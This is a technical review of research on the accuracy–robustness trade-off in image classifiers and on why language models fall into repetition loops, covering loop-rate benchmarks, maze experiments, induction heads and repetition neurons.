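Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the image datasets used in this debate do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any single colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can make two images identical by altering both only if the distance between them is at most twice the largest change the attacker can make to each.

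| Collection | Attacker's usual reach | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, the distance is more than twice the largest change the attacker can make.

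A short proof shows that a classifier can have 100% standard and robust accuracy when the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the class that contains the nearest possible input. An unaltered image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still gives the right answer.

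This result does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap. The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and the weak features follow bell curves, which extend without limit, so inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close. Their attacker also has to shift each weak feature by the whole distance between the two class centres, while typical attacks on pictures cover only a small part of the distance between classes.

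The existence proof assumes a classifier with access to every possible cat picture, but a learner has only a sample. The measured distances also come from finite collections, so there may be rare pictures that lie closer together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that such pictures are too rare to appear in the test sets.

Their own networks still showed the trade-off, and the results suggest that this was because robustness generalised poorly to new pictures. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training pictures but only 43.5% on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, sometimes helped. On pictures of house numbers, it raised one TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, although ordinary training with dropout still gave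 a higher standard accuracy of 96.7%. Dropout did not improve the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

### How correct extra examples can do harm

Limited data can produce a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when the task itself has none. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, using a learner that picks the rule with the smallest weights among all those that fit its examples exactly.

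Suppose the correct answer is always x₁ + x₃, and a learner picks the smallest weights for x₁, x₂ and x₃ that fit its examples. Its first example is the input (0, 0, 1) with the answer 1, so it picks the weights (0, 0, 1), which miss x₁ but correctly ignore x₂. A second correct example, the input (1, 1, 0) with the answer 1, changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The weight of x₁ is now closer to its correct value of 1, but the weight of x₂ has risen to 0.5 when it should be 0.

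Whether this is a net gain depends on the inputs the learner receives later. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 9, the correct example makes the learner worse, raising its average squared error from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. A third example, such as (1, 0, 0) with the answer 1, would determine all three weights and remove the error. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, and it can make a model worse in the same way until there is enough data to correct the side effects.

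The remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues study, robust self-training, uses unlabelled pictures, which are easier to obtain. An ordinary network labels them, and a second network then goes through adversarial training on both the original and the newly labelled pictures. For linear problems without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that this never raises the standard error, and that the robust error comes down to the same level. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra pictures, the trade-off became smaller but did not vanish:

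| Work | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Adversarial with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
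| Raghunathan and colleagues | TRADES with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

All these attacks allow changes of about 8 brightness steps, but the networks and attacks differ between the two works. An ordinary network that also used the extra pictures reached 96.4%, so the fairest estimate of the accuracy still lost to adversarial training is 4.6 points. Training against a different attack, which rotates and shifts the picture, raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%.

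The evidence on how training set size affects this tradeoff is not entirely consistent. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced standard accuracy less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved standard accuracy when they had few MNIST digits and reduced it when they had many. A 2020 theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues may reconcile the two findings. In their simple setting, when the attack is weak, the gap in standard accuracy between standard and adversarially trained models first widens and then closes as data increase. When the attack is strong enough to change the true answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data.

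Raghunathan and colleagues regard human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people do not notice the changes that fool networks. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than machines on some image tests, possibly because machines use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision shows that high accuracy and robustness are compatible, but it does not show whether a classifier can gain the last few points on a test without fragile features.

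### Smoothness and the size of a model

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a model can magnify a small change in its input. Consider n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, and a model with k parameters. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, L must be at least

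√(nd/k).

A small model can memorise its training data, but only with a function that changes steeply somewhere. For the 60,000 MNIST digits, each with 784 pixels, the lower limit on the function's maximum steepness is √784 = 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters and 1 for a model with 47 million.

The limit comes from counting functions. For many kinds of high-dimensional data, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, a property called isoperimetry. The chance that a given smooth function fits n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with k parameters can represent roughly e^k distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if k is at least about nd/L². This means L must be at least about √(nd/k).

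This theorem counts against the simple claim that more capable learners must be more fragile, because small models are the ones that cannot fit all the training data smoothly. Distilling a large model into a small one does not avoid the limit. Large size is necessary for a smooth fit but does not guarantee one, so a large model can still be fragile. The theorem also does not cover models whose training stops before they fit the noise.

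Estimates for real data are much less certain. The relevant d is probably far below the number of pixels, because natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images. With that adjustment, Bubeck and Sellke suggest that a robust ImageNet model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time, but they call this discussion highly speculative. Their theorem also assumes isoperimetry. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), about n parameters may be enough for data without it.

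### What these results leave out

These results concern small changes that an attacker chooses separately for each input. Distribution shift has no attacker, so it can do much less damage, even in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. If a new camera raises every feature by 0.06, the classifier that averages 10,000 weak features still recognizes class +1 but mistakes class −1 for class +1, so accuracy falls to about 50%. If the camera instead raises some features and lowers others at random, the changes nearly cancel out, and accuracy stays at about 99.9%. Only an attacker who knows the class of each input and shifts every feature toward the other class can push accuracy down to 0.1%.

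Predicting how a network will handle distribution shift therefore requires an assumption about how the new conditions change the features, which can't be inferred from robustness to small attacks. Of the ImageNet networks that Itazuri and colleagues tested, the adversarially trained one was more accurate on pictures with altered textures (11.1% against 6.9%) but less accurate on pictures with reversed colours (23.3% against 32.4%). For one natural shift, a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, Ilyas and colleagues cite the finding that a network's accuracy on the old set predicts its accuracy on the new one.

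The theorems apply even less directly to loops. A language model's choice of the next token resembles classification, with the vocabulary as the classes, but text can't be altered in small steps of brightness as an image can, so someone would first have to define a small change. Even then, the theorems would show at most that such a change can alter one token. A loop would also require that the altered token lead back to the same choice repeatedly, that sampling fail to break the cycle, and that the stop token remain improbable throughout. None of the models in these proofs takes its own output as input or has a stop token.

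A model that is more sensitive to small changes might leave a loop sooner. Each pass through a verbatim loop adds another copy of the repeated text to the context, and the model stays in the loop only if it continues the same way despite the extra copy.

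## Experiments that measure looping in language models

The proofs don't establish how often real models loop or which tasks cause it. Researchers have reported repetitive output since at least 2018. In 2020, Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to it under the name "neural text degeneration". They showed that models of the time, such as GPT-2, wrote generic and repetitive text when the software favoured the most probable tokens. In 2022, Jin Xu and colleagues studied how repetition reinforces itself, and in 2023 Huayang Li and colleagues linked repetition in a model's output to repetition in its training data. Pipis and colleagues, who recount this history, add that looping became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, but returned with reasoning models.

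*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) provides a baseline for the older models. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, both small models, each ended in a loop on 37 of 40 prompts. Half of the loops were about 23 tokens or shorter.

### Looping on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with publicly available parameters on 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, using 30 problems from 2024 and 30 from 2025. For each problem, they generated 20 responses at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives the results for greedy decoding, along with the rates under a stricter threshold of 60 appearances. B stands for billions of parameters.

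| Model | Looping (20 appearances) | Looping (60 appearances) |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% | 41% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% | 22% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

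The ranking within each family of models does not depend on the exact threshold, but a much looser one would have been misleading. Counting every response that repeated a 10-token sequence at least ten times would have raised the rate for QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%. The researchers read the additional responses and found that nearly all were not loops, such as a solution that used the same formula many times.

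Greedy decoding produces almost the same response every time, so the 20 responses to a problem contain little more information than one. The percentages are based on about 60 independent cases per model. The gaps are still too large to be due to chance, since 76% against 37% means about 46 problems against 22, and 30% against 4% means about 18 against 2 or 3.

OpenThinker3 1.5B loops more often than its teacher, and this is the main evidence that loops come from errors in learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. But the student is also about twenty times smaller, so the comparison does not show that distillation is worse than other training. Testing that would require a model of the same size that had learned to reason in some other way, and the nine models include no such pair. Reinforcement learning, which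 rewards a model for good answers, made little difference in the one case where the researchers could isolate it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning, and the two loop about equally often.

Training on reasoning texts matters more. The chat versions of Phi-4 and of one small Qwen model barely looped, even though the researchers lowered the threshold for chat models to ten appearances because their answers are shorter. Two other chat models looped, but less than the corresponding reasoning models.

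Harder problems caused more loops in most models. The researchers ranked the 15 problems of each contest by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The two Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would now present it in plain text, and this happened more on easy problems because they solved those more often.

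Looping declined as the temperature rose. The OpenThinker3 models mostly stopped looping at the higher settings, but their responses were still much longer than the teacher's. The same patterns for size and distillation appeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

The researchers also tested whether a loop comes from the model or from the text it has already written. They cut off responses by the student, OpenThinker3 1.5B, at the point where a loop began, and had both the student and its teacher continue from there. On the problem about pairing letters, the student looped again in all five greedy continuations and the teacher in none. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only 1 of the student's.

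On the problem about numbers divisible by 22, however, the result depended on when the teacher took over. When it took over after the student's first contradiction, it corrected the mistake every time. When it took over after the student had gone in circles several times, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck in the student's loop. This is a single example, but it shows that a confused and repetitive context can trap a model that rarely loops on its own. With sampling at temperature 0.7, the teacher made progress in 34 of 50 continuations from the same point.

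### A maze with a known solution

To trace loops to particular learning errors, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers (85 million parameters each) on an artificial task with a known ideal behaviour.

The task is a star-shaped maze. A start point leads to a junction with five corridors, each four steps long, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections between randomly labeled points and must write a walk from the start to the goal. In the training examples, every move has a 70% chance of going one step closer to the goal and a 30% chance of jumping back to the start. Under greedy decoding, a perfect learner would go straight to the goal.

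Nearly every step is easy to learn because most points have only one exit. The junction is harder because the model has to trace the connections back from the goal to find the right corridor. The transformers were large enough to represent this solution, but they did not learn it in training. As Proposition 3.1 predicts, they spread the right corridor's 70% probability over all five corridors. Jumping back was then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chose it repeatedly. Only 5.5% of the walks reached the goal, compared with the 20% expected from picking a corridor at random.

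Higher temperatures shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to about 20%. The training walks had always stayed in the correct corridor, so the models had no examples of trying a wrong corridor and then switching. When the training walks sometimes explored wrong corridors, accuracy at temperature 1 reached 72%, but the models' walks were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's (67 steps against 25). When the corridors were only two steps long, the models did learn the right choice at the junction, and the loops almost vanished.

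In a second experiment, the task was easy to learn. The training walk chose a corridor at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal was not there. A perfect learner would give each corridor a probability of 20% at every visit to the junction. The trained model's probabilities were only slightly off, but the errors persisted, and the same corridor had the highest probability on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to the same dead ends, and only 44% of the walks reached the goal. About 99% reached it at every temperature above zero that the researchers tried, and at temperature 1 the walks were not longer than they should have been.

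The model's second-ranked corridor also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Copying earlier choices cannot explain this, because greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked corridor.

A third maze, with ten corridors, combined the two effects. The training walk chose the correct corridor half of the time and otherwise one of four wrong ones, so each of those four had a probability of 12.5%. Greedy walks visited the corridor they chose most 17 times on average, and only 15% reached the goal, compared with 80% at temperature 1. The researchers suggest that this may be because the model recognises the corridor it has just walked down but cannot tell the other nine apart. It would then give the failed corridor 12.5% and split the remaining 87.5% equally among the others, at 9.7% each, which makes the failed corridor the most probable choice.

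The researchers also tested how a few repetitive training texts affect a loop that has already begun. In the first maze, they replaced 0.1% of the training walks with walks that went back and forth between the start and the junction forever. The model's early choices hardly changed. But as a loop continued, the probability of jumping back climbed towards 1, whereas without these walks it did not rise. At temperature 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of jumps from the junction to the start rose from 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%. In the second maze, 1% of the training walks had to be looping ones to produce a similar build-up, and they made little difference above temperature zero because sampling usually broke the loop before the probability built up.

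These figures come from a corrected version of the work. In the original experiments, the models processed filler tokens that the software should have hidden from them. The researchers retrained the affected models, and their main conclusions held, though some details changed, including the strength of the build-up in the second maze. The error did not affect the tests on real reasoning models.

The mazes show that errors in learning alone can cause loops. It is less certain whether such errors cause most loops in real models. The student that looped on the letter problem gave useful steps far less probability than its teacher did, as the first maze would suggest. But the researchers could not list all the steps available to the student or measure the probability of each.

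### Tasks designed to cause loops

Unlike AIME, Duan and colleagues' benchmark LoopBench was designed to make models loop. It has 100 items for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are calculations to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning on a grid, and what the researchers call logical paradoxes. GPT-5 wrote the items, and the tested models were instructed to show every step.

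A numerical loop is a string of digits that repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. A statement loop is a sentence or group of sentences that keeps recurring. The researchers ran the open models at temperature 0.6 and the commercial ones at their default settings. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
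| Distilled Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat model) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

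These results come from a stress test, and ordinary use should produce far fewer loops. On the 30 AIME problems from 2025, none of the open models looped more than 10% of the time at the same temperature, and almost none of the commercial models looped at all.

Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models, while numerical loops occur in every type. Duan and colleagues tested six of the commercial models with and without a thinking mode. With it on, all six had more statement loops and five had fewer numerical loops. The commercial models looped less than most open ones, but the comparison is rough because their default settings are unknown. The researchers write that most commercial models other than Gemini and Claude exceed 15% for numerical loops, but in their results only four of the eight entries for those models do.

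Some numerical loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues chose the limit of 500 because no item was supposed to need more digits. But one of their printed items asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The correct answer is 9,999 followed by a decimal point and 700 zeros, which counts as a loop if a model uses one token per digit.

Temperature strongly affected statement loops. In the distilled Qwen 7B, they fell from 61% at temperature 0.1 to 45% at 0.6 and 4% at 1.0, while numerical loops fell only from 31% to 17% and then 15%. In Phi-4-reasoning, statement loops also became rarer as the temperature rose, but numerical loops increased from 20% to 28% and then 39%, possibly because fewer runs got stuck on a sentence before reaching the digits. The three settings also differed in how many of the most probable tokens the software kept, so temperature may not explain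 the whole change.

### Does a paradox trap a language model?

The "logical paradoxes" in LoopBench are puzzles about what people can infer from one another's statements, not the device from *Star Trek*. Neither of the two that Duan and colleagues print contains a sentence like "I am lying". They report no separate loop rate for this task, so their results cannot show whether it causes more loops than long division does.

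The printed puzzles are still informative because both contradict themselves. In one, sixteen logicians stand in a four-by-four grid, and each can see the other numbers in their own row. A host announces that every row adds up to 50. Each logician could work out their own number immediately, yet for 35 rounds they all say that they do not know it.

The other puzzle places sixteen numbers on the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and it has no solution. Each pair of opposite corners must add up to 34, so the eight pairs total 272. But each cubic face must add up to 68, and two opposite faces together contain all sixteen corners, so the total must also be 136. Phi-4-reasoning-plus kept returning to the condition about opposite corners until it was repeating a fragment of it.

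Two other examples support this. In a puzzle about twelve liars and truth-tellers, Qwen3-32B found two consistent solutions. Working through the statements confirms that there are exactly two. But the model wrote that such puzzles usually have only one solution and that it must therefore have made a mistake, then repeated this paragraph until the end of its output. A distilled Qwen 32B received a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the first two disks may move only once each. It wrote that the task might be impossible, which it is, but kept trying.

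An unanswerable question may therefore cause a reasoning model to loop by prompting endless rechecking. This claim is much weaker than the one in fiction. The researchers don't show any model's answer to the puzzle about the logicians, and the other three examples are loops they selected. They also didn't compare contradictory puzzles with solvable ones of the same length. Models also loop on solvable contest problems, so a contradiction isn't necessary for looping.

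### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues conclude that larger models loop less, whereas Duan and colleagues find no significant link with size. Separating statement loops from numerical loops resolves much of this disagreement. At temperature 0.6, statement loops on LoopBench become rarer with size in both Qwen families, falling from 45% to 36% in one and from 10% to 4% in the other. These are closest to the loops that Pipis and colleagues counted. Numerical loops don't become rarer with size, and in the Qwen3 family they become more common. Larger models may be more likely to write out hundreds of digits, which would give them more chances to loop, but nobody has tested this.

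Larger models do not always loop less. At temperature 0.1, statement loops declined between the smallest and the middle model of each family, but not between 14B and 32B. Differences in training can also outweigh size. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a newer distilled model with 8 billion parameters, looped on 15% of LoopBench, while the older distilled Qwen 32B looped on 50%. Comparing models from different families can therefore hide an effect of size within each family. The 8B model's result also shows that distilled models do not have to loop a lot. It does not contradict the gap between students and teachers, because LoopBench does not compare this model with its teacher.

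The decoding settings also differed. Duan and colleagues used a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, while Pipis and colleagues used none. The distilled Qwen 7B looped on 49% of AIME problems when Pipis and colleagues tested it with greedy decoding, and on 17% of the 2025 AIME problems when Duan and colleagues tested it at temperature 0.1. The penalty, the slight randomness and the different definitions of looping could all have contributed to that gap.

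The measured rate of looping can depend heavily on how a loop is defined. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B looped in 57% of its responses to the 2025 AIME problems, while Duan and colleagues found 3% for a model of that name on the same problems. The higher figure includes any response with more than 20 self-correcting phrases, a repeated step heading, a second "Step 1" or more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. The responses contained only 0.9 self-correcting phrases on average, so at most about 5% can have had more than 20, and the other criteria must account for nearly all of the loops counted. The responses counted as loops were also correct more often than the rest (26% against 16%), so this measure evidently includes a lot of harmless repetition.

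*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found more looping in the smaller of two models, as Pipis and colleagues did. It counted how many failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems kept resuming from a line of reasoning already found to be wrong. Under greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of the failures of the distilled Qwen 1.5B model and 52% of those of the 7B model. With top-p sampling, the figures were 48% and 38%. These are shares of failures only, so they understate the larger model's advantage if it also fails less often.

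Larger models may enter fewer loops but stay in them longer. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a model's chance of leaving a loop on each pass at low temperature T is roughly e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is a barrier that the researchers measured for each loop. The median barrier rose from 3.0 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 4.8 in one with a billion. At T = 0.5, the formula gives an average of about 400 passes before the smaller model leaves a loop and 15,000 before the larger one does. These models are far smaller than current ones and have no reasoning training, so the pattern may not hold for the models in the other tests.

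### Loop rates for models from 2026

Newer models still loop, even at ordinary temperatures. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Google's Gemma 4 family on requests for long factual lists, such as the episodes of a television series. They used the default temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 1,536 tokens. On six such requests, 46 of 384 responses (12%) looped. Four of the six were rewordings of requests the researchers already knew to cause loops, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower.

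The highest looping rate was seven out of eight responses, when the smallest model had to list the 88 constellations without thinking first. In one response, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans". The researchers count four identical lines in a row as a loop, so a list like this counts even if it stops at entry 88.

The largest of the four models, with 31 billion parameters, looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* when its thinking mode was on, and in none when it was off. When allowed to write more, the two larger models sometimes produced thousands of tokens revisiting one fact they could not recall. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that gaps in the models' knowledge cause the looping, but they have not established this.

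*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes open models that repeat a line until the token budget runs out, sometimes in the middle of a tool call. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-centred models, describes a separate training stage added to reduce loops and notes that a single looping call can stall an agent's whole task. There appear to be no published loop rates for the leading commercial models released in 2026.

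## What happens inside a model that repeats itself

Loop rates measure how often models get stuck, not whether the parts of a model that learn patterns also cause the loops. To find out, researchers have examined open models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and their neurons, which process the information at each token separately.

### How an induction head continues a pattern

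An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. Suppose a model has read A B C A B, where each letter is one token. It arrives at C in three steps:

1. A head of another kind, a previous-token head, has added to each position a record of the token before it. The C in third place carries the record "after B".
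2. The current token is the second B. The induction head gives most of its attention to earlier positions with the record "after B", and the C is the only one.
3. The head raises the score of the token at that position, so C becomes a more likely next token.

Once the software has added C, the same steps lead from C to A, from A to B and from B back to C, whether or not the repetition is useful. These steps can complete a surname from earlier in a novel or, just as easily, copy a sentence that the model has just written for no good reason.

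The tendency to copy also gets stronger. In ordinary text, a common word has been followed by several different words, so the earlier matches support different predictions. In a loop, every earlier B was followed by C, and each pass adds another match. This may help explain why Pipis and colleagues saw next-token probabilities become more concentrated as a text repeated. But an induction head only adjusts the scores of possible next tokens, and the rest of the model can outweigh it, so a repeated phrase doesn't always start a loop.

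*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) connected these heads with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt without further training. Part of the evidence was that the heads form in the same short stretch of training in which this ability improves sharply. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the connection by setting the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, while a model with 3 billion stayed above chance but got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference, so the induction heads were responsible for most of these small models' performance on the task.

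### Neurons that drive repetition

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become active when a model repeats itself. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. They then compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the next 30. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the activity of those with the largest increases kept rising as the text repeated. The last layer had more of these neurons than any other layer, with a second, smaller peak in the middle layers.

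This comparison shows only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the neurons' activity. For each model, they took 100 new repetitive texts and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began. This reduced the number of texts that repeated by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, while switching off random neurons had a smaller effect. Raising the repetition neurons' activity increased repetition in texts that had not been repetitive. In one such text, about kitchen sink drains, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence normally and then began copying sentences it had written before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to encourage copying in general rather than particular words.

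Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of repetition to these neurons and leave the other 70% unexplained. The 30% is a loose estimate, and it could be too low if other parts of the model take over when the neurons are off. But raising the activity of random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, so some of the effect may come from any disturbance to the model.

The overlap with induction heads was partial. The two were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but mostly in different layers in Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B.

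### Can a model repeat less and still learn from its prompt?

If the same parts produce both loops and in-context learning, removing them should damage both. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested this in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons. The prompt contained ten short letter sequences, labeled "Foo" if they followed a pattern such as X H X H and "Bar" if they were random, and the model had to label an eleventh. Other versions used mirrored letters or word pairs such as a fruit followed by an animal.

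The researchers switched off 250 repetition neurons at a time from the early, middle or late layers. Separately, they switched off the 3% of attention heads that responded most strongly to repeated text. They made the same changes while the model was writing 100 texts that would normally become repetitive.

| Switched off | Share of patterns labelled correctly | Repetition in written text |
|---|---|---|
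| Early repetition neurons | Changed by less than 2 points | Almost unchanged |
| Middle repetition neurons | Fell by 2 to 7 points | Reduced |
| Late repetition neurons | Fell by 38 to 68 points | Reduced by up to 40% |
| 3% of heads | Fell by 53 to 77 points | Sharply reduced |

The losses in the last row partly reflect a shift towards answering "Bar", since the model without those heads labelled 3 to 38 points more of the random sequences correctly. Averaged over both kinds of sequence, accuracy still fell by 19 to 31 points, a large loss that supports the view that looping and pattern recognition share parts. Targeting these heads was an imprecise way to reduce repetition, though. Switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat, and switching off more than 3% of the induction heads made it increase again.

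Switching off the repetition neurons in the middle layers, by contrast, reduced looping with little loss of pattern recognition. It also changed the quality of translations into English by less than one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, whereas switching off the late neurons lowered it by 4 to 12 points. At least some repetition can therefore be removed without losing the ability to recognize patterns. However, these are simple tasks, and the middle neurons account for only part of the looping.

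Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. Their main evidence is that switching off both groups together lowered scores by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. But switching off both would also do more damage than switching off either one if the two groups worked independently. A more direct test would be to switch off the heads and check whether the neurons still activate.

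### Two ways into the same loop

The unexplained share of repetition may have a different origin. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences and used greedy decoding. The model ended up repeating itself in 82% of cases. For each of these natural loops, the researchers then wrote a second prompt that contained the looping passage twice. The model continued both prompts with identical text, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop began.

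In the natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start. Nearly all heads pushed slightly towards repetition, and none clearly pushed against it. In the copied loops, the probability started low and rose sharply around the second pass. A few heads contributed most of the push towards repetition, while others pushed increasingly towards tokens that would end the loop. One head in layer 8 supported only the natural loops, and one in layer 10 supported only the copied ones.

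Two other attention heads supported both natural and copied loops. In the natural loops, they became strongly active only at the second pass, when the context first contained two copies of the passage. This suggests that a natural loop can start for some other reason and that the copying machinery then helps keep it going. Under top-p sampling, once the context held several copies, the copied loops mostly kept the same text, whereas the natural ones tended to turn into a different repetition.

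The evidence for two mechanisms is correlational, because Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution from its output and did not switch any heads off. Their two conditions also differ in more than the origin of the loop. They selected the natural prompts because these led to loops, while the baseline for the copied loops was a single passage with nothing before it, so a low starting probability was to be expected. In the smallest model (70M parameters), the two conditions looked much alike. The largest (6.9B) showed a pattern similar to the 1.4B model's, but the researchers had to run it at reduced precision.

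The other origin may be uncertainty. Ivgi and colleagues (2024), cited in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, treat repetition as a fallback for a model that cannot identify a plausible continuation. The high confidence in natural loops does not rule this out, because the model may have been uncertain just before the loop began.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that some induction heads copy single tokens, while others copy whole words as units of meaning and help with tasks such as translating a word. With the token-level heads switched off, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The researchers did not study loops, but the result raises the possibility that a model prevented from looping verbatim would go on looping in different words.

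### Signs that a loop is beginning

The models in these experiments are mostly small and have no reasoning training, but Duan and colleagues examined two reasoning models, a distilled Qwen with 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the model's internal activity over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 groups to detect repeated meaning before any text repeats. In a run that ended in a statement loop, the sentences were already cycling through the same few groups while their wording still varied.

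This phase is full of words such as "But" and "Wait", which the model uses to begin another attempt. They tend to occur where the next token is especially uncertain. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping runs, both the number of these words and the attention they received peaked just before verbatim repetition began.

Duan and colleagues found that entropy, a common measure of uncertainty about the next token, dropped towards zero as the loop began. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. Two tokens with equal chances give an entropy of 0.69, and chances of 99% and 1% give 0.06. The model's internal activity at the same word also became almost identical from one repetition to the next, as expected near a fixed point.

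During these runs, attention concentrated on the start of the text and on roughly the last 128 tokens. Normal text produces the same V-shaped distribution, so the shape alone cannot cause loops. But once copies of one passage fill the recent tokens, the model attends mostly to repeated text.

Numerical loops begin differently because the task itself calls for long runs of digits, such as the zeros in a square root. These digits fill the recent context without the model generating a series of second thoughts.

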